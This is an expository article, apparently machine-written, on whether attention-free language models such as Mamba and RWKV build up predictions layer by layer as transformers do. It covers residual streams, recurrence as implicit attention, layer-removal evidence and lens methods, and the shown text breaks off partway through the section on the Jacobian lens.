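# Do attention-free language models build up information layer by layer as transformers do?

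## How transformers and attention-free models process text through their layers

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. To make its prediction, the model passes the text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, in a fixed order. The standard design is the transformer, which dates from 2017. Its characteristic component is attention, which lets each token position use information directly from every position before it.

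Researchers have a rough picture of how transformers process text through their layers. The prediction forms gradually, facts about the subject of a sentence appear around the middle layers, and many of the layers can be removed individually without much harm. It was hard to tell whether attention had anything to do with this until there were good language models without it. RWKV (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) and Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023) replace attention with a recurrence, a fixed-size memory that the model updates token by token. Both perform about as well as transformers of their size on ordinary language modelling. If they also build up their predictions gradually, the cause may be how the layers connect or the task of predicting text, rather than attention. Some commercial models combine attention and recurrence. IBM's Granite 4.0, for example, consists mostly of Mamba-2 layers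 with an occasional transformer layer between them.

### The residual stream

A model starts by looking up a vector for each token, its embedding. This is a list of numbers, 768 of them in the small transformer GPT-2 small and 2,560 in the mid-sized models that matter most here. The vector then travels up through the layers, and each layer adds something to it. After the last layer a matrix, the unembedding, converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, as *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) lays out for GPT-2 small. The running vector is the residual stream. There is one for each token position, and its basic rule is

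h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

where h(l) is the stream on entry to layer l and F is whatever that layer computes. Each layer has its own F.

F first normalises the vector, rescaling it to a standard size. It computes an update from the rescaled copy, and the layer adds that update to the original, unscaled vector. This arrangement is called a pre-norm residual block. The first transformers normalised after the addition instead. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, point out that nearly all recent transformers are pre-norm, as are Mamba and RWKV. They think it is unclear whether step-by-step refinement would describe models with the older arrangement at all.

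Applying the rule at every layer makes the final vector the sum of the embedding and all the layers' updates. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal property of pre-norm transformers. An update stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its opposite, so layer 30 can use what layer 3 added without layers 4 to 29 having to pass it along. Researchers can also ask how much any layer contributed to the sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists this additive flow among the properties that make transformers easy to analyze. However, each update depends on all the earlier ones, so removing one also changes the later ones.

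The rule as written also doesn't show that, in a layer that moves information between tokens, F takes in the streams at earlier positions as well as the one it updates. The architectures differ in how F takes in those earlier streams.

### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer layer has two components. The first, attention, is the token mixer, the part that moves information between positions. It computes three shorter vectors from the normalised vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update position t, it takes the dot product of the query at t with the key at every position up to and including t, divides each result by a constant, and applies a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values, which a final matrix maps back to the width of the stream. A layer runs many of these operations,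 called heads, in parallel.

The other component is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which widens the vector with one matrix (typically fourfold), applies a nonlinear function, and narrows the vector again with a second matrix. The MLP reads the stream at each position separately, so it can use information from earlier in the text only if attention has already brought that information to the current position.

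In the usual transformer layer, attention runs first and the MLP takes the updated stream as its input. The Pythia models, a suite of transformers that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released for research in *Pythia* (2023), instead run attention and the MLP in parallel. Both take the same input, and the layer adds both outputs to the stream at once. This difference matters here because researchers often compare Mamba with Pythia-2.8B.

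To process the next token, a transformer needs the keys and values of all previous tokens, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Gu and Dao describe attention as not compressing the context at all, whereas a recurrent model must compress everything it will later need into a state of fixed size.

### Inside a Mamba block

Mamba repeats one kind of block. The sizes below are for Mamba-2.8B, the largest model in the original family, and the order of operations follows the walk-through of Mamba's code that Danielle and Paulo posted on the forum LessWrong.

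The block normalises the incoming stream vector and applies two separate projections, each widening it from 2,560 numbers to 5,120. One output continues towards the recurrence, and the other later acts as a gate.

The block then applies a short convolution to the first copy. For each of the 5,120 channels, it replaces the current number with a learned weighted sum of the numbers at the current position and the three before it, and applies a nonlinear function. The convolution therefore mixes information between tokens, as the recurrence does. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, trained small Mamba models on an artificial task in which the answer depended on three neighbouring tokens. They then cut every connection by which the recurrence could carry those tokens forward. The output hardly changed, because the convolution was carrying the information. Its reach grows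 by three positions with each block, so even a two-block model can use information from six tokens back through convolution alone. The result shows that blocking the recurrence does not block all movement of information between tokens. It does not show that convolution dominates in real text, since the tasks were synthetic and the relevant tokens were close together.

The third step is the recurrence, a state-space model (SSM). Each channel keeps a small state of 16 numbers. At every token, the block shrinks the old state by some factor, adds a contribution from the current token, and computes an output from the result. Earlier SSMs used the same factors at every token, but Mamba computes them from the current token, which Gu and Dao call selection. Selection depends mostly on the step size Δ. The larger Δ is, the more of the old state the block discards and the more strongly it writes the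 current token, so a Δ near zero leaves the state almost unchanged. The shrinking factor is exp(ΔA). Because Δ is always positive and the learned parameter A is always negative, this factor lies between 0 and 1, which keeps the state from growing without bound over a long text.

Selection greatly improved accuracy on a test in which the model had to reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among filler. Gu and Dao's block reached 56.4% accuracy with a fixed recurrence and 99.8% with a selective one.

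Finally the block multiplies the output of the recurrence, number by number, by the gate (the second copy from the beginning, after a nonlinear function), projects the product from 5,120 numbers back down to 2,560, and adds it to the stream. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, write the update compactly as

o = W(s × g)

with s for the output of the convolution and recurrence, g for the gate, and W for the last projection.

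Mamba has no separate MLP. Gu and Dao merged the MLP's widening, gating and narrowing with the recurrence into a single uniform block. An experimenter can switch off attention in a layer of an ordinary transformer and leave the MLP running, but in Mamba, setting s to zero makes the whole product zero, so the per-token computation disappears along with the token mixing. The newest version of the design, *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), alternates recurrent blocks with MLP blocks, as a transformer does, and drops the short convolution.

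RWKV stays closer to the transformer's layout. Each layer has a time-mixing part, which replaces attention, and a channel-mixing part, which resembles an MLP. *HFRWKV* (2026), a paper on hardware for these models, describes each part as having its own residual connection and its own normalisation at the input. Time mixing computes keys and values, as attention does, and takes a weighted average of the values. An earlier token's weight depends on its key and shrinks with each step back in time by a constant factor, learned separately for each channel. The current token gets a separate bonus, and a gate then scales the result. Because the decay is regular, the model can update the average from a small running state without revisiting earlier tokens. Unlike Mamba's, the decay in this original version does not depend on the text. RWKV's counterpart to the short convolution is the token shift,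 which blends each position's input with that of the previous position. Channel mixing also uses the token shift, so it draws on the previous position as well as the current one, unlike a transformer's MLP. Later versions changed the details, for example by enlarging the state from a vector to a matrix.

### Across layers and across tokens

We can picture the computation as a grid, with the tokens of the text along the bottom and the layers stacked above them. Information moves up through the residual stream, from layer to layer at one position, and sideways through the token mixer, from earlier positions to later ones within a layer.

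Recurrent models have a residual stream, which passes from layer to layer, and a recurrent state in each layer, which passes from token to token. The two are easy to confuse because the literature calls both the "hidden state". In Mamba-2.8B, the stream at one position holds 2,560 numbers, while the recurrent state of one block holds 5,120 × 16, or 81,920. The next block has no access to that state except through what the output projection adds to the stream. So a block may hold a great deal of information about the earlier text that is not in the stream at the current position, and that may enter the stream several tokens later or never.

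A transformer has the same upward path through its layers, but it carries information from earlier positions to later ones in a growing store of keys and values instead of a state. In both architectures, the information carried across positions in layer l comes from the streams that entered layer l at earlier positions. Sharma and colleagues therefore write the Mamba block as a function of all those vectors, as one would write attention.

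Information can take many routes through the grid. For example, given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the model should predict "Paris". It might retrieve the association between the tower and the city at the position of "Tower", then move "Paris" to the last position in a higher layer. Or it might move only the tower's identity to the last position in an early layer and retrieve the association there. The designs of both kinds of model allow either route.

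### What a recurrence computes

How different from attention is a recurrence, really? The simplest case has a state of one number:

s(t) = a(t)s(t−1) + b(t)x(t)

y(t) = c(t)s(t)

Here x(t) is the input at token t, s(t) the state and y(t) the output. The factor a(t) sets how much of the old state survives, b(t) how strongly the current input enters, and c(t) how the state translates into output. Suppose the state starts at zero and a three-token text yields these values:

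| Token | a | b | c | Input x | State s | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2 | 10 | 2.6 | 5.2 |

At the second token, the model keeps half of the old state (0.5 × 2 = 1) and adds a quarter of the new input (0.25 × 4 = 1), so the new state is 2. At the third token, the state is 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, and the output is twice that, or 5.2.

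Now substitute each state into the next, so that the states drop out and only inputs remain:

y(3) = c(3)a(3)a(2)b(1)x(1) + c(3)a(3)b(2)x(2) + c(3)b(3)x(3)

With the numbers filled in, this is 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2, the same result. The output at the third token is a weighted sum of all the inputs so far, with weights 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The oldest token has the most weight in this example because only it entered at full strength.

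The same substitution works for any length of text. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, applied it to Mamba's recurrence and concluded that Mamba performs an implicit form of attention. If that is right, the label "attention-free" is not quite accurate. The weights still differ from a transformer's. In the example they sum to 1.4, whereas softmax weights always sum to 1, and they could be negative if b or c were negative. The more important difference is how the weights are computed. The first token's weight in the third output contains a(2), a factor set by the second token. If a(2) had been 0.01, that weight would have dropped from 0.8 to 0.016, and it would have stayed small for every later token, however relevant the first token proved to be. A transformer can ignore a token at one position and use it at the next, but a recurrence with a one-number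 state cannot recover a token whose weight has decayed. Mamba's state has many thousands of numbers that decay at different rates, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

In each block of a trained model, the projections and the convolution compute the inputs x from the streams at that depth, not directly from raw tokens. By the fortieth block, those streams already contain the outputs of the previous thirty-nine blocks.

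### Why layer counts do not match

Mamba-2.8B has 64 blocks, while Pythia-2.8B has 32 layers, each with attention and an MLP. The two models are about the same size and have residual streams of the same width, so their layer counts differ because a Mamba block has fewer parameters. Counting only the large matrices, Gu and Dao put a transformer layer at 12D² parameters, where D is the width of the stream, and a Mamba block at 6D². They therefore use two blocks for every transformer layer, and the developers' package page, PyPI's *mamba-ssm*, gives the same reason for the doubled count. Not all models use this ratio. The 8-billion-parameter models in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) have 32 transformer layers and 56 Mamba layers, respectively.

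Parameters are only one way to count. One can also count how many times in succession the model adds to the stream, and there Pythia's parallel layout makes a difference:

| Model | Layers or blocks | Parameters in each | Successive additions to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | about 79 million | 32 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 64 | about 40 million | 64 |
| RWKV-3B | 32 | about 85 million | 64 |

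By this count, RWKV resembles Mamba, although it has the same number of layers as Pythia. An ordinary 32-layer transformer, in which the MLP follows attention, would also make 64 additions.

Pythia-2.8B has 32 layers and Mamba-2.8B has 64 blocks, so layer 20 is more than halfway up Pythia but less than a third of the way up Mamba. Paulo and colleagues adjust for this in their plots by dividing the layer number by the total, but each Mamba block is still a smaller fraction of its model. One would therefore expect removing a single block to reduce Mamba's performance less than removing a single layer reduces Pythia's, even if the two models spread their work in exactly the same way. One would also expect smaller changes between neighbouring blocks in Mamba. No conversion between the two is right for every purpose. For example, treating two consecutive Mamba blocks as one layer evens out the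 parameters, but the pair then contains two token mixers where a Pythia layer has one.

In other respects the models are unusually well matched. Gu and Dao note that Mamba, Pythia and RWKV were trained on the same text, split into tokens the same way, for about 300 billion tokens each, although RWKV saw the text in shorter stretches (1,024 tokens against 2,048). Mamba-2.8B scored somewhat higher on a set of standard tests, averaging 63.3% accuracy against 59.1% for Pythia-2.8B and 59.6% for RWKV-3B. A difference in the models' internal workings could in principle reflect that gap in quality rather than the architecture, but it would not be due to different training data.

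### Four claims about gradual integration

Gradual integration means that a model builds up its prediction over many layers through small updates. The term covers several things that researchers measure in different ways, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for the others. It is better to split the idea into four separate claims.

1. The prediction becomes readable step by step. To test this, one takes the stream at some layer, converts it into a distribution over words with a method known as a lens, and checks how well that distribution predicts the text. The claim holds if the intermediate predictions improve steadily with depth. It fails if they are useless until some late layer and then suddenly good.

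2. The model recalls facts and moves them in a characteristic order. Given "Michael Jordan professionally played", a transformer's answer depends at first on the stream at the end of the name, in the early and middle layers, and later on the stream at the end of the prompt. One tests for this by copying vectors from a run on one prompt into a run on another (say, one about Pelé) and seeing where the copy changes the answer.

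3. Most single layers can go at modest cost. Here one bypasses a layer, so that F is zero and h(l+1) equals h(l), and measures how much worse the predictions get.

4. Successive updates are small and consistent. This is a matter of geometry: how long each update is compared with the stream it joins, and whether neighbouring updates point in similar directions. No word or fact comes into it. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025), for example, measures how much representations vary over depth, both locally and globally, in Mamba, RWKV and Pythia models.

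A model can pass one test of layer-by-layer buildup and fail another. If one block near the top of a 64-block model computed nearly all of the prediction, the other 63 could be removed with little effect, but the prediction would become readable all at once. Another model's updates could be small and steady but lie in directions that do not affect the unembedding's output, until the last block turns them into a prediction. Its geometry would be smooth, but a simple lens could not read the prediction from earlier layers. A small update may also be indispensable if every later layer depends on it, so a model with smooth geometry can still contain a layer that cannot be removed. The order of recall involves movement between tokens as well as between layers, so a model could refine its predictions smoothly at every position while moving facts across the text in quite different layers from a transformer.

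All these imaginary models are consistent with the residual rule, which requires layers to add to the stream but doesn't limit how much any layer adds or where in the stack it does so.

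## Four explanations for gradual integration

One explanation is that the residual rule, even if it does not dictate how the layers divide the work, determines this in practice once the model is trained. Another is that the pattern comes from the task of predicting text from left to right, and a third is that the type of token mixer determines where in the stack the work gets done. The fourth is an objection to the comparison itself. If Mamba computes a hidden form of attention, then finding the same pattern in Mamba and in transformers does not show that attention is irrelevant.

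More than one of these can be right, because they explain partly different things. For example, residual connections might be why updates are small, while the task might determine at which word a model recalls a fact.

### The residual explanation

The idea comes from image recognition, where residual networks and the closely related highway networks made it possible around 2015 to train classifiers with a hundred layers or more. Removing a layer from a residual network barely raised its error, and shuffling the layers of a 110-layer one raised the error only gradually. In a 15-layer network without residual connections, removing any one layer pushed the error on a ten-class image test to about 90%, no better than guessing. Most researchers had assumed that each layer turns its input into a new, more abstract representation. If that were true of residual networks, removing a layer should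 have made them fail too, because the next layer would have received input unlike anything in its training.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, explained these earlier findings by proposing that successive layers refine one estimate instead of computing something new each time. Let A be a feature's final value and a(k) its value after layer k. If the layers refine a single estimate, each should be right on average, so the mean of a(k) − A over the data should be zero for every k. Subtracting this condition for one layer from that for the next shows that each update must also average zero. In a 50-layer classifier run on 5,000 images, the mean error was close to zero in three of the four groups of layers, and the spread of the errors shrank from layer to layer. The shrinking spread is the stronger evidence, because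 updates that are large for every image can still cancel out and average zero over the data.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave the idea a different mathematical form. With u(l) for the update that layer l adds, the stream at the top of a stack of L layers is

h(L) = h(0) + u(0) + u(1) + … + u(L−1)

Now let Loss(h) be the training loss the model would incur if it stopped at h and applied its output step directly. In a language model, the output step is the final normalisation and the unembedding, and the loss is low when the correct next token gets a high probability. For a small update u,

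Loss(h + u) ≈ Loss(h) + u · g

where g is the gradient of the loss at h, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The dot product u · g is negative when the update points against the gradient. Suppose g = (0.6, −0.8) and u = (−0.1, 0.05). Then u · g = −0.06 − 0.04 = −0.10, so the update lowers the loss by about 0.1. The approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the update's length, so it is good for small updates and unreliable for large ones.

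Applying the approximation at every layer gives

Loss(h(L)) ≈ Loss(h(0)) + u(0) · g(0) + … + u(L−1) · g(L−1)

Training pushes the left side down. If all the updates are small, it has to do so mainly by making the dot products on the right more negative, which means the layers move the stream in a direction that lowers the loss. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that training encourages each block to update the representation with something like a step of gradient descent, the procedure used to train the network's weights. But the formula constrains only the sum, so one layer can raise the loss if the others make up for it.

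Jastrzębski and colleagues checked this on four residual image classifiers. The updates pointed against the gradient at every block, most clearly in the higher ones. When they attached the classifier after successive blocks of the last stage, accuracy rose very gradually. The lowest blocks fitted this account less well. In two of the four networks, the first few blocks changed the representation by up to twice its own length, and removing them was catastrophic. They therefore describe early blocks as building a representation and later blocks as refining it. The later blocks don't all perform the same step, because forcing them to share one set of weights, without further adjustments, made the network worse.

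Paulo and colleagues extend the argument to language models. If the sum above is split at layer l, the final stream is h(l) plus all the later updates. The simplest lens drops the later updates and decodes h(l) directly. The tuned lens first passes h(l) through a linear map, trained separately for each layer to bring the lens's predictions close to the model's final ones. Neither lens is defined in terms of attention. Paulo and colleagues argue that, conceptually, the tuned lens needs only pre-norm residual blocks, which Mamba and RWKV also have.

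The case for the residual explanation is quite good. Transformers and attention-free models add updates to a residual stream in the same way, and small updates trained together tend to move that stream towards a better prediction. The image classifiers show the same pattern without using attention or predicting text, which is evidence against attention or language being the cause.

The trouble is that the derivation assumes small updates, and their smallness is a large part of what needs explaining. Imagine two residual networks with four layers each. For simplicity, suppose that each layer's contribution to the correct answer's score does not depend on the other layers:

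| Network | Contributions of layers 1 to 4 | Score after each layer | Cost of removing each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Concentrated | 0, 0, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 4, 0 |

Both networks use the residual rule, and both finish with a score of 4. The additive form therefore allows gradual integration but does not guarantee it. Removing a layer lowers the score by 1 on average in both networks, so an experimenter could not tell them apart from the average alone.

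The final loss is also the same for both networks, since it depends only on the total, so something else in training must favor the even split. One candidate is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If the penalty grows with the square of each contribution, it is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 for the even network and 16 for the concentrated one. Another candidate is the path the gradient takes. Because h(L) contains h(l) unchanged, every layer receives the gradient from the top of the stack directly, plus corrections from the layers in between. Early in training, when updates are small, the corrections are small too, so all the layers receive nearly the same gradient and start to contribute. It is also possible that no single layer can compute the whole answer. This explanation has little to do with residual connections, because a hard enough problem needs several layers in any network.

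Adding an update to an unchanged input does not guarantee useful refinement, as a language experiment by Greff and colleagues themselves shows. They varied a few layers inside a small language model and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would give the same uncertainty (lower is better). A plain layer gave 92.6 and four residual layers gave 91.3. Highway layers, which use a learned gate to control how much of the old value is kept, gave 79.1. The varied layers processed single words before passing them to a recurrent network, so the result is only weak evidence about deep modern stacks.

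The residual explanation would be less plausible if a well-trained pre-norm language model's intermediate predictions stayed useless until one late layer. Large, systematic differences between residual models would also count against it, since a shared cause cannot explain why the models differ. If networks without residual connections also integrated information gradually, the connections would not be necessary for gradual integration.

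### The task explanation

The residual rule is the same at every token position, so it cannot explain why a model would recall a fact at one word and not another. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the reason lies in the task. They call this speculation, prompted by similarities they found between Mamba and a transformer. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. At each position, the model can use only the text up to that point.
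2. A name often takes several tokens, and the first ones may not identify anything. Mamba's tokeniser splits "Eiffel" into "E", "iff" and "el", and "Tower" comes after that. The model cannot reliably recognise the subject before the name ends.
3. Once it has recognised the subject, facts about it help to predict much of what might follow, whether the sentence goes on to the tower's location, its height or its designer.
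4. The end of the name is therefore the first moment at which recalling those facts is both possible and useful, and training will favour recall there in any architecture.

The argument also implies an order in depth, because a token mixer can move only information that has already entered its layer. If the model retrieves "Paris" at the token "Tower" in layer 20, only the mixers above layer 20 can move it to the end of the prompt. Recall must therefore happen in a lower layer than transport. This holds for both attention and recurrence, regardless of how large the updates are.

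The argument is weakest at its fourth step, because early recall can be possible and useful without being necessary. A model could carry only the tower's identity forward and look up the city after reading "is located in", when it is clear which fact the sentence needs. This might even suit a recurrent model better, since an identity may take up less of the fixed-size state than a collection of facts about height, location and designers. Training does reward early recall, but mainly through later tokens, whose gradients reach the name through the token mixer. The token right after "Tower" is usually something like "is", and knowing the city hardly helps to predict it.

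The argument also covers only part of gradual integration, because it concerns facts about named subjects, and predictions can improve with depth where there are no names. Sharma and colleagues cite experiments by Grazzi and colleagues on in-context regression, in which a model sees pairs of inputs and outputs and must predict the output for a new input. In both Mamba and transformers, the error fell more or less steadily from layer to layer. The task explanation could be broadened to cover this result by claiming that any hard prediction requires many steps. But that version would not easily explain the image classifiers, which refine their answers gradually without predicting a next token. The classifiers show that next-token prediction isn't necessary for gradual refinement, though they don't refute the task explanation, because two tasks can produce the same pattern for different reasons.

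A direct test of the task explanation would use a model trained to fill gaps in a text that it can read in both directions. Such a model can use the whole sentence at every position, so the end of a name has no special status. If the model still recalled facts at the last token of the name, left-to-right order could not be the cause. A capable left-to-right model of any architecture that recalled facts at the end of the prompt would weaken the explanation just as much. Comparing Mamba with Pythia cannot separate the task explanation from the residual one, because both models have residual connections and predict text from left to right.

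### The mixer explanation

The first two explanations lead one to expect that transformers and attention-free models will look alike. On the mixer explanation, they should differ.

Attention keeps a separate key and value for every earlier token, so a transformer can select information from those tokens after later words appear. At the end of "The Eiffel Tower is located in", it can form a query that reflects the word "located" and retrieve the relevant information from the position of "Tower". A recurrent block writes its record of "Tower" into the state before it processes "located", and it can later read only what remains in the state. If this forces recurrent models to select information earlier than transformers do, the two should divide their computation among layers differently.

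Some evidence for this comes from models that contain both kinds of mixer. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, trained 48-layer models with 350 million parameters and varied how many of the layers used attention instead of a recurrence. Perplexity was 8.60 without attention, 8.38 with one attention layer and 8.26 with six, but it rose to 8.50 with 24, and an ordinary transformer scored 8.68. Dao and Gu suppose that the recurrent layers do the general processing while attention retrieves particular earlier tokens, which the recurrent layers would otherwise have to keep in their compressed state. The results fit that account, since a single attention layer brings about two-thirds of the best improvement. The exact location of the attention layers made little difference, however, as long as they were spaced out and away from the very top and bottom, which suggests that retrieval doesn't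 have to happen at one particular depth.

Synthetic recall tests give mixed evidence that the size of the state limits what a model can look up. Dao and Gu used a task in which the model reads many pairs of keys and values and must later produce the value for each key. Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, improved steadily as its state grew from 16 to 64 to 256, which is consistent with such a limit. But the original Mamba struggled, and Mamba-2 beat it even when their states were equally small, for reasons Dao and Gu could not identify. Mamba-2 also beat standard attention in this setting, so a recurrent model is not necessarily worse at retrieval.

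The most direct evidence comes from removing layers. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) found that removing layers near the input did the most damage in transformers, while in Mamba models the layers at both ends mattered most. They also examined Zamba2-2.7B, a hybrid with 9 attention blocks and 45 Mamba blocks. The attention blocks make up 16.7% of the layers but accounted for only 10.4% of the total damage from removing layers one at a time. Both kinds of block share a residual stream, a training set and a task, so none of these can explain the difference between them. The mixer might explain it, but removing a Mamba block also removes gated processing that a transformer does in its MLP.

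Even so, "differently" is a vague prediction. One could argue that a recurrent model should recall facts in low layers, before its state loses the details of the name, or equally that it should recall them in high layers, to avoid filling the state with facts it may never need. Because the view is compatible with both outcomes, neither would support it much. It would be weakened if transformers and recurrent models showed matching profiles after correction for the number of layers, or if the attention and recurrent layers of a hybrid proved interchangeable at the same depth.

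### The implicit-attention objection

All these comparisons assume that Mamba lacks attention. The unrolled recurrence casts doubt on that, because it makes each output a weighted sum of the inputs so far, with weights that depend on the text. Ali and colleagues arrange the weights in a matrix. In the one-number case, the weight of token j in the output at token i is

α(i, j) = c(i) × a(i) × … × a(j+1) × b(j)

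The factor c(i) comes from the current token, like a query, and b(j) comes from the earlier token, like a key. The product of the a's measures how much of the earlier contribution remains. The original Mamba has 16 state numbers per channel, each decaying at its own rate, so its matrix is the sum of 16 such matrices. Ali and colleagues plotted such matrices for a small Mamba model beside the attention matrices of a small Pythia model. The two looked similar, and in both, links between distant tokens appeared mainly in the deeper layers. This is weak evidence, because they compared the matrices by eye and had rescaled them in different ways.

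Dao and Gu make the connection exact for one kind of attention. Linear attention uses the dot products of queries and keys as weights directly, without a softmax. With single numbers as values, its output is

y(t) = (q(t) · k(1)) v(1) + … + (q(t) · k(t)) v(t) = q(t) · [k(1)v(1) + … + k(t)v(t)]

The bracket does not contain the query, so a model need not store the earlier keys and values separately. It can keep the bracket as a running state S and update it at each token:

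S(t) = S(t−1) + k(t)v(t)

Multiplying S(t−1) by a decay factor a(t) gives a state-space model, with k in the role of b, q in the role of c, and v in the role of the input. One can compute it token by token, as a recurrence, or all at once, as a matrix of query–key products multiplied entry by entry by the decays. Dao and Gu call this equivalence state-space duality. It holds exactly when all the numbers in a state decay at the same rate, a restriction they built into Mamba-2. They note that the connection covers only certain kinds of attention.

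Attention-free models lack the softmax attention that transformers use, and a small example shows why this matters. Take three tokens with keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and values 5, 7 and 3, with no decay. The state adds up each key times its value, going from (5, 0) to (5, 7) to (6.8, 9.4). To look up the first token's value, the model uses the query (1, 0) and gets 6.8 instead of 5, because the third key overlaps with the first. A longer query doesn't help, since it scales the right and wrong parts of the answer equally. A longer query does help with softmax. The query (20, 0) gives the three tokens scores of 20, 0 and 12, so the third token gets about 0.0003 times the weight of the first, and the output is 5.00.

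A state of two numbers can hold two perpendicular keys, but a third has to interfere with them. More generally, Dao and Gu show that a state of N numbers limits every block of the weight matrix below the diagonal to rank N, so all the rows in a block are combinations of at most N patterns. A softmax has no such limit, and reproducing it exactly with a running state would take infinitely many numbers. The equivalence therefore covers mixing with weights that depend on the text, but not the softmax's normalisation and sharpening or unlimited access to past tokens.

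Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2025), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extend the idea from the recurrence to almost the whole block. They write the gate, the activation and the short convolution as matrices too, and multiply them all into a single one:

H = (gate) × (recurrence) × (activation) × (convolution)

They do the same for RWKV and for Griffin, a recurrent design from Google DeepMind. Including the extra parts improved accuracy when they used the matrices to pick out the main object in a photograph. For a Mamba image model, the full version classified 79.6% of pixels correctly, against 72.4% for the recurrence alone. For simplicity, they leave out biases, the linear layers that do not mix tokens, and part of RWKV's token shift.

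Zimerman and colleagues count RWKV as attention because they define attention as any linear mixing of tokens whose coefficients depend on the tokens themselves. The weights in the original RWKV do sum to one, as in a softmax. But they involve no query, so within each channel the ratio between the weights of two earlier tokens stays the same at every later position. The model cannot give more weight to "Tower" at one word and to "Eiffel" at the next, except by using different channels. The definition is broad enough to make the objection correct almost by stipulation.

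It is less clear how much the three designs have in common in practice. Ali and colleagues state a theorem that one Mamba channel can express every function that one transformer head can, and that the reverse is false. A year later, the same three researchers described explicit attention as relatively more expressive than implicit attention. The later statement fits better with the limits of a fixed-size state.

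The strength of the objection depends on which feature of attention is thought to cause gradual integration. Mamba is a fair test if the cause is the softmax or the ability to fetch any past token, because it has neither. But Mamba does have text-dependent mixing, so no similarity between Mamba and Pythia can rule that out as the cause. A better test of that explanation would be an older SSM such as S4, whose mixing weights are the same for every text. Finding gradual integration there would defeat the objection. Failing to find it would be harder to interpret, because such models are weaker at language.

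### What each view predicts

The predictions below follow from the arguments above, but not all of them come from the researchers who proposed the views. The table shows where a view has no implication for a kind of experiment.

| View | Readouts at each layer | Recall of facts | Removal of single layers | Hybrid models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual explanation | Predictions improve steadily in all pre-norm residual models | No prediction about which token matters | Most layers cost little, whatever the mixer | Attention and recurrent layers behave alike at the same depth |
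| Task explanation | Predictions improve with depth in any capable model, but the shape is open | Recall at the end of the subject's name, then transport in higher layers, in every left-to-right model | No firm prediction | The same order of recall, whichever mixer carries the fact |
| Mixer explanation | Curves differ in shape between transformers and recurrent models | Facts move between tokens at different depths | Damage falls on different parts of the stack | Attention layers specialise in retrieval and differ from their recurrent neighbours |
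| Implicit-attention objection | Mamba resembles transformers, while models with fixed mixing may not | The same, except where recall needs a softmax or more memory than the state holds | Similarity between Mamba and transformers says nothing about text-dependent mixing | Differences appear mainly where exact retrieval of earlier tokens matters |

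## What can be read from each layer and from the recurrent state

A language model normally applies its unembedding only after the last layer, but the residual stream has the same width at every layer, so researchers can also apply it at intermediate layers and see which words it produces. They call such methods lenses and use them to test whether a prediction becomes readable step by step. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, the readings improve with depth. The strength of this evidence depends on the lens, because each one relies on assumptions about how layers store information. Recurrent models also keep much of the information from earlier tokens in a state outside the residual stream, which the usual lenses do not read.

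### The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens comes from a 2020 post by a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist. It takes the stream h after some layer, applies the model's final normalisation, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix U:

logit lens = softmax(U · norm(h))

The logit lens shows the prediction the model would make if every layer after the one being examined added nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a twelve-layer model that is given "A B C A B" and should continue with C. The lens might show C entering the twenty most likely tokens at layer 6 and ranking first at the last layer.

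The logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores information in the format the unembedding decodes. Training doesn't guarantee this, since a layer can use another format as long as a later layer translates it. A layer may therefore already contain the answer even when the lens can't read it. The lens also shows only a correlation between the residual stream and a word, so the model may not use a word that the lens finds.

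The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a translation step. Each layer l gets its own matrix A(l) and vector b(l):

tuned lens = softmax(U · norm(A(l)h + b(l)))

The model's weights stay fixed while researchers train A(l) and b(l) on ordinary text. The goal is to bring the lens's distribution q close to the model's final distribution p, by minimising the sum over all tokens w of

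p(w) · log(p(w) / q(w))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical. The tuned lens approximates all the later layers with one linear map and one constant shift, which are the same for every text. For a stream of 2,560 numbers, the matrix A(l) has about 6.6 million entries, so the lens itself can do a fair amount of computation.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which takes its matrix from the model's own derivatives. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here each entry gives the change in one number of the final stream per small change in one number of h. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables over a thousand prompts and over pairs of positions, with t for the position of h and t′ for the same or a later position:

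J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

Jacobian lens = softmax(U · norm(J(l)h))

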